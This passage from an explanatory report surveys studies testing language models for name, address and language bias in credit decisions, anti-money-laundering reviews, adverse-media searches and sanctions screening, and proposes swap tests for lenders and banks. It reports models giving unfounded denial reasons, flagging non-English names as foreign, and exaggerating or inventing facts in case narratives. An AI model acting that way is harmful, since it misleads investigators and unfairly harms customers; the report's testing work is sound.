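| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 points | 15 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 points | 13 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 points | 11 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.6 points | 2 of 15 | 12 of 15 |

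The largest gap was for Hispanic tracts in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of the minority-tract versions and 34.0% of the White-tract versions, a difference of 20.6 points before rounding. Llama-Open-Finance-8B, a version of the same model with extra training on finance and business, had somewhat smaller but still large gaps, so a lender can't assume that a specialized model is safer.

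Two features of the study probably make these gaps larger than a lender would see in practice. Every source application had failed with a real lender, so the set contains many weak or borderline cases and none of the easy approvals that make up most of a lender's work. The prompt also left out credit scores, savings and employment history, because the public records do not include them. Without this information, a model may give more weight to the neighborhood. In addition, about 53% of the applications for Hispanic tracts in Texas had no suitable White tract to match, so the results may not apply to them.

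The cue also differs from those in name-swap tests because it is a number for the tract's minority population. The models might react less to a street address or a place name. All four models date from 2024 and have between 7 and 8 billion parameters. The results are strong evidence against using these models with these data fields, but weak evidence about how a larger, current model would treat an address in the Bronx.

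### Reasons for denial

Agarwal and colleagues' most useful finding for testers is that a model can treat an applicant differently even when it rejects both versions of the application. A test that records only decisions misses this difference. Mistral-7B had almost no gap in decisions, but it gave applicants in Hispanic tracts in New York an average of 3.47 reasons for denial, compared with 2.56 when the same applicants appeared in White tracts.

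Some of the additional reasons had no basis in the file. Llama-3.1-8B cited insufficient collateral in 39.7% of these denials for Hispanic tracts in New York and in 25.4% for the matched White tracts, although the loan-to-value ratio was identical. A neighborhood can affect a house's sale price, but these tracts were in the same metropolitan area and had similar incomes, so they differed mainly in their ethnic makeup. Llama-Open-Finance-8B cited credit history more often in minority tracts in seven of the 15 comparisons, even though the prompt contained no credit history.

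Mistral-7B often gave "Other" as its reason for a denial. In the comparison of Hispanic and White tracts in New York, it did so in 51.3% of the Hispanic-tract denials and 7.7% of the White-tract ones. An applicant denied for their debt-to-income ratio can pay off a loan or correct an error, but "Other" gives them nothing to act on. A lender that passed it on would also struggle to meet its legal duty to give specific reasons.

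The prompt did not include the lenders' decisions, so the models did not learn these reasons from them. The models' reasons overlapped little with those the real lenders had recorded, and in three of the four models the overlap was slightly smaller for the minority-tract versions. The extra reasons were therefore mostly ones the lender had not given.

### When anti-bias instructions backfire

Agarwal and colleagues repeated the whole test with three added instructions: to be fair and comply with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), to ignore the neighborhood, and to act as a fair-lending examiner. No instruction reduced the gap in all four models.

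The instruction to ignore the neighborhood worked best in Llama-3.1-8B, where it cut the average gap in denials from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but in Qwen2.5-7B the gap widened slightly. Asking Llama-3.1-8B to act as an examiner widened its gap to 14.1 points. The general instruction to be fair widened Qwen2.5-7B's gap from 4.1 to 6.8 points.

The instructions also changed the reasons the models gave for denials. After the instruction to be fair, Qwen2.5-7B gave minority-tract applicants fewer and less specific reasons than White-tract applicants. In Illinois, it cited "Other" in 68.1% of Black-tract denials and 41.7% of White-tract denials, and it cited nearly every specific reason less often for Black tracts. Without the instructions, Llama-3.1-8B showed no difference in how often it cited credit history, but a difference appeared under all three.

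These results seem to contradict Bowen and colleagues, whose "use no bias" instruction eliminated the approval gap. One possible explanation is that GPT-4 Turbo was much more capable than the models Agarwal and colleagues tested. Another is that a line reading "Race: Black" is easy to recognize and ignore, whereas a model may not connect a tract's income and minority share with bias. Agarwal and colleagues also sent every prompt in a chat format that the models had not been trained on, which may have weakened the added instructions. Rerunning the test in each model's own format would show whether it did.

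### Why the direction differs between studies

The 2024 models mostly disadvantaged Black applicants, while many of the 2026 models slightly favor them. Newer training could explain the reversal, but so could differences in the studies' files, prompts and cues. Nobody appears to have run the same lending test on both generations, although Vohra and Ravikiran cite a study of résumé screening in which the direction did reverse between older and newer models.

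The choice of cue alone can change the result of a bias test. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) asked three models for medical, salary and legal advice while signaling the user's race by name, dialect, earlier conversation or an explicit label. Names produced little or no average difference between Black and White users. Dialect and explicit labels often produced a difference, and in GPT-5.2's legal advice some cues favored Black users while others favored White users. A lender therefore cannot predict the effect of a name from a test that states the person's race, whichever group that test favors.

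Overcorrection may also play a part. Developers train models to avoid bias against disadvantaged groups, and this training could lead models to rate those groups higher than others when a prompt mentions race. That would fit Chupilkin's results, but Chupilkin leaves the cause open and suggests comparing models at different stages of training. Overcorrection may not be new, since it could also explain why Command R offered Black applicants rates 97 basis points lower in Cook and Kazinnik's simplest prompt.

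The choice of applicant files mostly affects the size of the gap a test finds between groups. Bowen and colleagues found the widest gaps among applicants with weak credit, and a model that approves everyone cannot show an approval gap. The choice of outcome can affect which group the model appears to favor. In Cook and Kazinnik's simplest test, Mistral was more willing to approve Black applicants with low credit scores than White applicants with low scores, but it quoted the Black applicants higher interest rates. A study of approvals alone would therefore have reported the opposite bias from a study of rates alone.

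Irrelevant details can change which applicant a model prefers. In a small exercise in *Contextual StereoSet* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026), Claude Haiku chose among three loan applicants with similar finances. It always chose Mueller when the prompt was set in California in 1970 and Patel when it was set in Dearborn in 2024. The applicants also had different places of worship, so the exercise cannot isolate the effect of the name, and Basu and Chakraborty do not present it as an audit.

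### What a lender can infer about its own system

A lender can use these figures to judge how worried to be and where to look first, but not as estimates for its own system. A lender that runs a small open model from 2024 and includes neighborhood statistics in its prompts has good reason to expect a problem. One that gives complete financial files to a recent, large model should expect names to matter less, though they may still have some effect.

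Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, found that older models gave worse advice about people with names associated with Black Americans and women, for example on buying a car. Including a relevant figure in the prompt counteracted the difference, while descriptive details had mixed effects and sometimes widened it. If the same holds for credit decisions, tests may need to focus more on a loan officer's written comments than on the applicant's bank balance.

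The lender should test addresses as well as names, and record interest rates and refusals as well as decisions and reasons. If its production prompt contains an anti-bias instruction, it should run the test with and without that instruction. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes a way to look for cues nobody thought of. A model rewrites a loan application with and without a given feature.

A test also has to be large enough to detect a small gap. If the two decisions differ in 5% of matched pairs, a lender would need about 2,300 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.3-point approval gap like the one GPT-4 Turbo showed for names. The two recent name-swap studies each used 12 loan files, far fewer than a lender could draw from its own records.

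Lenders to small businesses have even less evidence to rely on. US fair-lending law covers small-business loans, but no one appears to have published a name-swap test of them. Such a test would have to change the company's name and the owner's name separately and together, since a model might treat a company called Ergashev Fittings differently from one called Northside Fittings whose owner is named Ergashev.

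## Testing fraud, money-laundering and due diligence reviews

A review for fraud or money laundering usually takes several steps, and a name can affect each of them. Suppose a customer named Hosseini receives a deposit from a cousin. One model labels the deposit foreign because of the cousin's name. Another rates Hosseini's risk and counts the foreign deposit against him. A third searches the news, finds a convicted smuggler with the same name and adds the conviction to the file. A fourth writes the case narrative, the account of suspicious activity that a human investigator reads before deciding what to do. The narrative wrongly describes Hosseini as having foreign income and a criminal record.

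Each step may add only a small name effect, but the next step treats its output as fact. A bank therefore needs to test the steps separately as well as together. Researchers appear to have published a name-swap test only for the first step, labeling payments. Studies of the other steps describe how the systems work and how often they are wrong. Those findings help in designing a test, but the studies don't measure name effects.

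### Labeling payments as foreign

In *MortarBench*, Toles, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions that loan officers ask about applicants' bank statements. For the name test, they added a deposit, described only as "ACH CREDIT" and a name, to a synthetic statement. (ACH is the American network for transfers between bank accounts.) They then asked seven models which deposits "could be of foreign origin". For each language, they made ten personal names from lists of the most common given names and surnames. The table shows how often each model flagged the deposit.

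| Model | English names | Spanish and French names | Arabic, Hindi and Chinese names, original script | The same names in Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20% | 75% | 100% | 83% |
| Qwen3 32B | 30% | 65% | 100% | 57% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 35% | 100% | 57% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 20% | 40% | 77% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15% | 100% | 23% |
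| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| Average | 15.7% | 46.4% | 92.4% | 52.9% |

The models flagged 74.0% of the deposits when names in the five non-English languages appeared in their usual script, and an average of 52.9% when the names were in Latin letters. With Latin letters, the rate was 77% for Chinese names but only 43% for Arabic and 39% for Hindi. DeepSeek and Kimi, both from Chinese developers, flagged every Chinese name in either script.

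Company names had a larger effect than personal names. Toles and colleagues invented ten companies and machine-translated their names into each language. The models flagged 18.6% of the English company names and 83.4% of the non-English ones. That gap was 64.9 percentage points, compared with 58.3 for personal names. GPT-5.5 never flagged a personal name in Latin letters, but it flagged six of the ten Spanish company names and five of the ten French ones, which a bank testing only personal names would have missed.

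Each model saw only ten names per language and script, so one name changes a rate by 10 percentage points. If a model flagged none of the ten names, its true rate could be as high as about 31%, and if it flagged all ten, its true rate could be as low as 69%. Small differences between two models or two languages may therefore be due to chance, but the difference between English and non-English names is much too large for that. The test also used only one question and one style of payment description.

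### Script as evidence of origin

The models were arguably right to react to the script. American payment records are normally in Latin letters, so a deposit labeled in Chinese characters is unusual, and a foreign sender is one possible reason. The question was also which deposits "could be" foreign, which is broad enough to cover any deposit with even a slight sign of foreign origin.

The objection has some force, but script is weak evidence of where a payment came from. It shows which language someone used to write the name, and a bank in Los Angeles can have a customer who writes in Chinese. The "ACH" label suggests a domestic payment, since most payments on that network are domestic. More importantly, script cannot explain why the models flagged Spanish and French names three times as often as English ones, even though García is one of the ten most common surnames in the United States.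 It also cannot explain why names from the other three languages were flagged even more often when written in Latin letters than Spanish and French names were.

The reply works less well for GPT-5.5 and Gemini. GPT-5.5 reacted to personal names only when the script changed. When names were in Latin letters, Gemini flagged Chinese ones but no Arabic or Hindi ones. Much of the effect measured for both models therefore comes from a situation that a lender would rarely see, so testers should write names as they appear in the bank's own records. They should also ask which deposits the statement shows are foreign, to see how much of the gap comes from the words "could be".

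### What a stricter review procedure changed

Toles and colleagues also tried a procedure they call CRIT. The model lists every deposit that might be relevant, states the assumptions needed to include each one, and rates its confidence from 1 to 5. It should give a 5 only when including the deposit requires no assumptions, and the software discards every deposit rated below 5.

On average, CRIT reduced the gap between English and non-English personal names from 58.3 to 33.1 points. GPT-5.5's gap almost disappeared, and the model flagged only one of 180 personal and company names. For company names, the average gap fell from 64.9 to 49.4 points, but it widened from 70 to 78 points for Claude and from 64 to 84 for Kimi. Both models stopped flagging English company names but kept flagging most of the others. They gave the top confidence rating to all ten company names in Chinese characters,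 although a name alone doesn't show where money came from.

CRIT probably works partly by changing the question from what could be foreign to what is certainly foreign. That makes a model flag less overall, which is a drawback in money-laundering work. On the benchmark's general questions about transactions, GPT-5.5 missed at least one relevant transaction 7.7% of the time with CRIT, up from 1.3% without it.

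### Hawala and other payment services

The name of a payment service can have a similar effect. Hawala is an informal system in which brokers in different places pay out money for each other's customers. Low-income migrant workers often use it to send money home, but it has a reputation for links to crime and terrorism. Toles and colleagues added a mention of a deposit to questions unrelated to foreign payments and varied the payment service named.

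Replacing an American service such as Venmo with a mainly foreign one such as Alipay or M-Pesa made the models include the deposit in their answers only 2.8 percentage points more often on average. When an informal system was named instead of a foreign electronic service, Gemini included the deposit 23.2 points more often and GPT-5.5 about 18 points more often, while Claude included it 7.1 points less often.

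These results are much weaker than the ones for names. The rates move in steps of about 14 points, which suggests seven answers per service and model. For Gemini, that would mean 15 of 28 answers for the informal systems and 17 of 56 for the foreign electronic services. One of the four "informal" names, *huikuan*, is also the ordinary Chinese word for a remittance. Gemini reacted most to "hundi" and "hawala", so a larger test should report each word separately. CRIT nearly closed Gemini's gap but opened one of about 18 points in Claude, so a bank can't assume a procedure that helps one model will help another.

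### Separating behavior from group membership

Banks next rate the customer, often with conventional statistical models. A model may flag customers from one country more often than others because of the country itself or because of differences in how those customers use their accounts. *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms* (Multerer, Inchingolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate these two causes.

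In an invented example, a model flags accounts for review using the customer's group and whether the account has a high volume of payments.

| | Flag rate, ordinary accounts | Flag rate, high-volume accounts | Share of accounts with high volume | Overall flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 5% | 15% | 50% | 10% |
| Group B | 2% | 12% | 20% | 4% |

The total gap is 6 points. To split it, the analyst works out how often the model would flag group A if its members used their accounts the way group B does, with 20% high-volume accounts:

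0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 15% = 7%

The direct effect is 7 − 4 = 3 points, which the model adds because of group membership alone. The indirect effect is 10 − 7 = 3 points, which come from the difference in payment volume. Multerer and colleagues consider a direct effect unfair and an indirect effect possibly acceptable.

The total difference in flag rates can combine large direct and indirect effects that partly cancel. Multerer and colleagues trained three models on about five million synthetic transactions, with each account's country as the protected attribute. One model flagged accounts labeled French at a rate 29% higher than accounts labeled American. The direct effect raised the flag rate by 171% of the American rate, while the indirect effect lowered it by 141%. The country labels in this dataset are arbitrary, so the result is not evidence about real French customers.

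The model with these large direct effects also improved most when it received country and behavior data. Its F1 score, which combines misses and false positives, rose from 0.20 to 0.42. But the most accurate model, with a score of 0.58, relied very little on country, so good detection doesn't always depend on it.

The method depends on assumptions about what causes what. Multerer and colleagues inferred each account's country from its bank's name or, failing that, from the most common currency in the bank's outgoing payments. When they changed the country to the United States, they left the currency unchanged, which would produce some American accounts that pay in euros. The analyst also has to decide which behavior is a legitimate reason for suspicion. Multerer and colleagues mention international students, who may have new accounts and payments from abroad for innocent reasons.

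A name-swap test measures the direct effect of a name, because the payments stay the same. Banks need the path method when they compare real customers, whose names and behavior both differ. The path method can fail if an earlier step distorted the record of behavior. If a language model labels the cousin's deposit as foreign because of the name, Hosseini's profile will show foreign income, and the analysis will count the resulting suspicion as part of the acceptable path. The bank should check how each behavioral variable was produced before treating that variable as legitimate.

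### From a name search to a risk score

Adverse-media screening starts with a web search for the customer's name. Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank (2026) built an open-source system for this in *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance*. It downloads the top ten results and splits the pages into short passages. For each page, the system selects the most relevant passages and has a language model answer three questions on a scale from 0 to 1: whether the page describes a person with the customer's name, how negative the description is, and how risky the person's reported activity is. The system averages the answers to each question across the pages. The model then uses the scores and its own explanations to answer a final question, "How high-risk is doing business with this person", again from 0 to 1.

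Chernakov and colleagues tested the system on prolific computer scientists, politically exposed persons (people who hold or have held prominent public office), people on financial regulators' watchlists and people on the US sanctions list. The table shows the mean risk scores.

| Group | Grok 4.1 Fast | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4.1-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 0.015 | 0.028 | 0.029 |
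| Politically exposed persons | 0.073 | 0.087 | 0.063 |
| Regulatory watchlists | 0.179 | 0.169 | 0.167 |
| US sanctions list | 0.863 | 0.819 | 0.730 |

The scores rise in the expected order, but they are weak evidence of how the system would score ordinary customers who share a name with a criminal. A prolific researcher has many web pages, so most of the top ten results will probably be harmless pages about the right person. If a plumber with no web presence shares a name with a convicted fraudster, all ten results may be about the fraudster. The system's first question doesn't prevent this error, because the correct answer is yes for any page that "describes a person named" the same as the customer, including a page about the fraudster.

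If eight of the ten pages describe the fraudster and get a risk score of 0.9, and the other two describe the plumber and get 0, the average is 0.72. A birth date or employer would help the model tell the two people apart. The system can use such details in its search but requires only a name. Chernakov and colleagues acknowledge that it may mix up people who have common names, but they did not test it on namesakes.

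Heavy press coverage can raise the score even when the system has found the right person. A mayor fined once for a late tax return may appear in eight articles about it, while a shopkeeper with the same fine appears in none. The model's final score depends partly on whether the evidence is consistent across pages, so eight reports of one event may look like strong confirmation. The system also gives old stories the same weight as new ones.

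Namesakes may be a smaller problem for companies. In *KYBench*, Ahn, Eber and Jagarlamudi (2026) tested adverse-media systems on 47 real businesses for the software company Taktile. Only 1.5% of the false positives involved the wrong company. In 69%, the model had found something real but minor, such as an old story or an unproven allegation. But the sample may include few businesses with confusing names. Names could also affect the more common error, because a model could treat the same minor story as serious under one name and trivial under another.

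### A swap test for adverse media

A tester first has to keep the search results the same between runs, which Chernakov and colleagues' system can do by saving and reusing them. The tester then writes a short customer file with a birth year, town and occupation, and prepares ten web pages, some of which report a crime or a fine. Four swaps cover the main risks.

| Swap | What the tester changes | What stays fixed | Expected result |
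|---|---|---|---|
| Name | The name of the customer and of the person in the news, in the file and on every page | All reported facts | Same score |
| Namesake | Whether the convicted person on the pages shares the customer's name | That person's birth year and occupation, which differ from the customer's | Low score in both versions |
| True match | The customer's birth year and occupation, to match the convicted person's | The shared name and the pages | Score rises equally under every name |
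| Coverage | The number of articles about one fine, from one to eight | The fine itself and the total of ten pages | Almost the same score |

The tester should run the namesake and true-match swaps under names from several groups. A model might accept a conflicting birth year as proof that a customer named Bradley is a different person, but still give a customer named Karimov with the same conflict a high score. The tester needs both tests because a model that gives everyone a low score would pass the namesake test but fail the true-match test.

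Saved pages remove the effect of the search engine, so the tester has to measure that effect separately by running live searches for a sample of real customers' names and counting how many of the first ten results report a crime by someone else. If the count is higher for one group, its members will start with worse evidence even if the model treats all names alike. English-only searches could have the opposite effect by missing crimes reported in other languages.

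These tests need repeated runs. Ahn and colleagues ran three systems three times on each business, and the systems gave consistent verdicts in only 71% to 83% of cases. One run flagged an oilfield company for a settled employment lawsuit, while two runs cleared it on the same evidence. Three phrasings of the same task also gave F1 scores from 77.1% to 87.1%, so the tester should use the bank's exact prompt.

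Tests should also check whether names change the model's stated confidence. Ahn and colleagues recommend sending only low-confidence cases to a person, which they estimate would cut analysts' workload by 93%. Under that rule, no one will review a wrong verdict if a name raises the model's confidence enough that the case no longer counts as low-confidence.

### Case narratives

The case narrative is the last step before a person decides, and often the part they read most closely. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that OCBC, a bank in Singapore, uses to look for money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money. A statistical model scores each customer. A language model then receives the ten factors that most affected the score and explains them to an analyst.

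The language model's listed inputs do not include the customer's name, which limits the scope for a name effect. The scoring model excludes gender and ethnicity but includes age and country of domicile. Zhang and colleagues warn that these could act as proxies, and that the narratives may influence analysts. In their tests, the language models sometimes exaggerated a factor's contribution to the score by up to tenfold.

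Analysts confirmed money mules in 89% of the new system's alerts, compared with 61% under the old rules. The new system may well be better, but the analysts had also read the narratives, so the 89% is not an independent check. The bank also retrains the scoring model on confirmed cases, so if a narrative makes customers from one country sound more suspicious, some of the resulting errors could enter the training data.

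Other systems add names when they write the report. *Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi et al., 2025) describes one that drafts suspicious activity reports, which American banks file with the government. The system hides names and other sensitive data while it analyzes the case, then restores them for the draft. It can also add negative news and watchlist entries. A test of the analysis alone could therefore miss harsher language about some names in the draft. When Naik and colleagues gave raw case data to older models such as GPT-4, the models invented interactions and transactions. It is unknown whether these inventions depend on the name.

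Human review may not correct these problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes evidence of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The size of this bias depends on the task and how accountable the person is, so a bank should measure it among its own investigators.

To test whether names affect how a model writes case narratives, a tester can generate narratives for the same case under different names and then replace every name with "the customer". Investigators who don't know the original names decide whether to escalate each case. If they escalate more of the narratives written under Uzbek names, the wording alone has changed their decisions. The tester should also count the statements in each narrative that the case file doesn't support.

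### Fraud alerts, scams and merchants

Current models make many mistakes on money-laundering alerts. *Can AI spot AML red flags?* (Randall, 2026) reports on a December test of 14 models by Bretton AI, which sells AI services to banks. The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, passed 43% of the cases. To pass, a model had to make the right decision and produce an accurate, defensible record. The models' decisions matched those of human analysts 65% of the time. For 11 of the 14 models, at least 70% of wrong decisions were errors of judgment, not mistakes in reading the data. In an earlier Cove Labs test of 110 fraud scenarios, the best models got one in three risk ratings wrong (O'Donoghue, 2026, *Best LLMs gets 1 in 3 financial crime risk ratings wrong*).

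Neither report mentions a test of names. A name is more likely to matter when a model has the facts but is unsure what they mean, so errors of judgment suggest where to look for an effect. Eight of the 14 models in Bretton's test missed necessary escalations more often than they flagged harmless activity. A name-swap test that counted only false positives could therefore overlook a model that fails to escalate guilty customers with familiar names.

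Evidence on how names affect fraud detection is scarce, partly because the available data is limited. *Understanding Structured Financial Data with LLMs* (2025) notes that two of its transaction datasets hide even the variable names, so a model may be given a number with no indication of what it measures. *FinTrust* (2025), a broad benchmark of financial models, tests fairness in credit scoring and in preferences between industries, but not in fraud or money-laundering work. Banks have the realistic files needed for such tests but can rarely share them.

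Work on scam messages has a similar gap, as no published test appears to change only the sender's name. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026) finds that language models often detect fake postal or toll notices with links, but struggle with scams that develop through conversation and wrongly flag many harmless messages. A tester could present the same harmless message, such as a request for rent, as coming from "Emily" or "Chinedu", since a false alarm would block a legitimate payment or conversation.

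The closest study of merchants comes from Visa. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five models describe the risks of merchant categories, such as grocery stores and pawn shops, and then grade each other's descriptions. For four of the models, the risk levels agreed moderately to strongly with Visa's transaction data. The models never saw individual merchants' names, so the study can't show whether they would rate two pawn shops differently because of their owners' surnames. However, hiding the name of the model that wrote each description reduced the models' bias for or against their own work by about a quarter on average.

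Merchant names often reveal the type of business, so a future test should change only the surname, for instance from "Bradley Pawn" to "Nguyen Pawn", and keep the category code, sales and refund history the same.

A bank can also add name swaps to checks it already runs. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) changes a fact in a money-laundering alert, for example by removing a link to a high-risk counterparty, and checks that the recommendation and the cited evidence both change accordingly. A name swap would use the same software, but the recommendation and evidence should stay the same. Running both tests on the same alerts would catch a model that passes the name test only because it ignores most of the file.

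## Testing sanctions screening

A sanctions check begins with a name, so a tester can't simply require that the result stay the same when the name changes. Governments publish lists of people and companies that banks may not serve, and a bank's software compares each customer's name with every name on those lists. Because spellings vary, the software runs a fuzzy search, which gives each pair of names a similarity score and raises an alert when the score reaches a threshold. A level-1 reviewer then compares the customer with the list entry, mainly on name and date of birth, and either clears the alert or escalates it to a level-2 investigator.

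If the search raises no alert for a listed person, no reviewer sees the case. If the reviewer wrongly clears an alert, the bank does business with someone it should turn away. If the reviewer escalates an innocent customer, an investigator loses time and the customer may have to wait for an account or a payment.

A fair screening system gives equally strong evidence equal weight at every step, whether the customer is called Weber, García or Abdurrahman and whether the sanctions list records the name in Latin or Cyrillic letters.

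### TransUnion v. Ramirez

In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a Nissan Maxima at a dealership in Dublin, California. The dealer ran a credit check through TransUnion, one of the three large US credit reporting agencies. The report carried an alert that Ramirez's name matched one on the list kept by the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC. According to the US Supreme Court's opinion in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), a salesman refused to sell him the car, saying he was on a "terrorist list", and his wife had to buy it in her name.

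TransUnion's software compared only first and last names. The listed person's name was similar but not identical to Ramirez's, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules no right to sue for some wrongly labeled* (2021). Comparing dates of birth as well would probably have shown that they were different people.

Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with such alerts in their files. A jury awarded them more than $60 million, about $7,300 each, and an appeals court cut the total to about $40 million. The Supreme Court overturned that award by five votes to four. It held that only the 1,853 people whose reports TransUnion had sent to businesses had suffered a concrete harm, so the other 6,332 could not sue for damages in federal court. The Court did not approve matching on names alone.

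Five months later, the CFPB advised in *Fair Credit Reporting; Name-Only Matching Procedures* (2021) that name-only matching violates US law, which requires credit reporting agencies to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". The CFPB also explained why the errors affect some groups more than others. In the 2010 census, 26 surnames covered a quarter of the Hispanic population, while it took 319 to cover a quarter of the non-Hispanic White population. Surnames cluster in a similar way among Asian and Black Americans. Members of these groups are therefore more likely to be mistaken for a stranger with the same name, even when the software treats every name alike.

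The CFPB withdrew the opinion on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. It described the withdrawals as "not necessarily final" in its Federal Register notice (2025), but does not appear to have reissued the opinion since. The accuracy requirement is still law. In an earlier case against TransUnion, a federal appeals court in 2010 upheld a ruling that comparing only names with the OFAC list did not meet this requirement. Both the requirement and the withdrawn opinion concern credit reporting agencies, not banks screening their own customers.

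### How a search misses a listed person

Bank of Scotland made the opposite error. In February 2023 it opened an account for a person on the UK sanctions list and then processed 24 payments worth more than £77,000. The customer's passport used a different transliteration (a spelling of a name in another script) from the one on the list, and the bank's software did not match the two, according to *United Kingdom* (2026), a summary by the law firm Duane Morris. Britain's Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI) fined the bank £160,000. OFSI's *Sanctions compliance in practice* (2026) now tells firms to ask whether their screening can handle spelling and transliteration variants.

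Fuzzy searches handle such variants poorly because they compare letters. The simplest measure, edit distance, counts the single-character changes needed to turn one name into another. Turning Abd al-Rahman into Abdurrahman, the Turkish spelling of the same name, takes four changes, but turning it into Abd al-Rahim, a different name, takes only three. Any edit-distance threshold that accepts the first pair therefore also accepts the second.

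The best-known evidence that language models improve sanctions screening comes from *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025), a study by Federal Reserve Board staff. Models produced 92% fewer false positives than the best fuzzy matching method and detected 11% more true matches. However, Allen and Hatfield tested only organization names and street addresses from ten Western countries. They left out personal names because so many on the OFAC lists are transliterations, and they note that the lists' most common languages of origin are Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi. A model may know that Abdurrahman and Abd al-Rahman are the same name, but the study didn't test this.

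Allen and Hatfield also propose having software decide the easy pairs and send a model only the pairs with a fuzzy score between 45 and 98. This cut processing time by 45% without losing accuracy on their data. But they chose the limits using Western names, and two transliterations of the same name could score below 45 and never reach the model. A bank that copies the design should set the lower limit using names from every tradition among its customers.

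### Huyut's experiment

Huyut, who works at a Turkish bank, tested the search and the level-1 review on personal names. The watch list held 7,103 entries from the UK and EU sanctions lists. Huyut created 12,200 synthetic customers, of whom 1,200 were listed persons and 11,000 were not. The listed persons appeared under six kinds of name, with 200 customers for each. Half had a date of birth that matched the list, and half had a small discrepancy, such as a swapped day and month.

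Some of the innocent customers were namesakes of the listed person, born at least five years earlier or later. Others shared the listed person's date of birth but had a different, similar-looking family name. The rest were a general population with random dates of birth.

The table shows how many of the listed persons the search found with fuzzy matching alone and with embeddings added. An embedding represents a name as a list of numbers, so software can compare names by how close their numbers are, even when the names are in different scripts.

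| Name in the customer's file | Fuzzy search | Fuzzy search and embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Exact listed name | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Alias on the list | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Changed word order or a dropped part | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| One or two typing errors | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Turkish romanization of a Cyrillic name | 90.5% | 96.0% |
| Turkish spelling of an Arabic-origin name | 69.0% | 74.0% |

The fuzzy search missed 83 listed persons, 81 of whom had transliterated names. Embeddings recovered 22 of the 83 but raised the number of innocent customers with alerts from 135.5 to 176.6 per 1,000 screened.

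For the level-1 review, Huyut gave every alert to three open models and to simple rules, all under the same written policy. The most important rule, called the policy rule here, clears an alert when the dates of birth conflict. It can't distinguish a different surname from a different spelling of the same one, so in the fuzzy-only test it escalates every other alert. The table shows the results for alerts from the fuzzy search. The last column leaves out 21 customers whom Huyut had built wrongly.

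| Reviewer | Innocent customers escalated, per 1,000 screened | Listed persons wrongly cleared, all customers | Listed persons wrongly cleared, without the 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy rule | 24.4 | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 16.9 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 7.0 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.6 | 1.5% | 1.6% |

The models escalated fewer innocent customers because they could distinguish similar surnames. The policy rule escalated everyone who shared a listed person's birthday and had a similar-looking surname, while Gemma correctly classified nearly all of those surnames as different. A stricter rule that escalated only exact date matches did far worse, wrongly clearing 49.1% of listed persons.

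### How 21 customers reversed the safety result

Huyut's program changed one digit of the day of birth to create a small date discrepancy. If the result was an impossible day or one after the 28th, the program used the 18th instead. A listed person born on the 30th could therefore become a customer born on the 18th. Both digits differ, so the policy treats the dates as conflicting and allows the reviewer to clear the alert.

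This happened to 21 listed persons, and the search raised alerts for 20 of them. The policy rule correctly cleared all 20, but the test counted each clearance as a miss. DeepSeek and Gemma escalated all 20 and Qwen escalated 19. These escalations went against the policy, but the test counted them as correct.

Huyut's non-inferiority test compared each model's miss rate with the rule's. A model passed only if the 95% interval for the gap lay entirely below 2 percentage points, a margin Huyut set before the experiment. With the 21 customers included, all three models passed. Without them, the rule missed nobody and all three models failed, with gaps of 1.6 to 2.2 points and 95% intervals with upper ends of 2.5 to 3.2 points. These intervals all lie above zero, so the models did miss more listed persons than the rule, but it is uncertain whether the true gap exceeds 2 points.

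A small trial run had contained two of these faulty customers, so the rule's miss rate was 1.8% instead of zero. Huyut did not investigate at the time. Testers should include a rule that cannot make a certain kind of error and trace any apparent error of that kind, because the test data must be at fault.

### The trade-off for one bank

Suppose a bank's fuzzy search raises alerts on 10,000 innocent customers a year, and each escalated case takes an investigator half an hour. In the same year, twenty people on the sanctions list try to open accounts, ten under their exact listed names and ten under Turkish spellings of their Arabic-origin names. At Huyut's rates, the search finds everyone in the first group but misses an average of 3.1 people in the second. No reviewer can catch those people, because the search raises no alerts for them.

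| Reviewer | Innocent customers escalated | Investigators' hours | Listed persons wrongly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (escalate every alert) | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| Policy rule | 1,800 | 900 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1,250 | 625 | 0.32 |
| Qwen | 520 | 260 | 0.37 |
| Gemma | 40 | 20 | 0.26 |

Gemma makes fewer errors of both kinds than the other two models, so the bank's choice is between Gemma and the rule. Gemma saves about 880 hours a year and wrongly clears one listed person about every four years. Most banks would see far fewer than 20 listed persons, so such an error would be rarer, but it would still be illegal.

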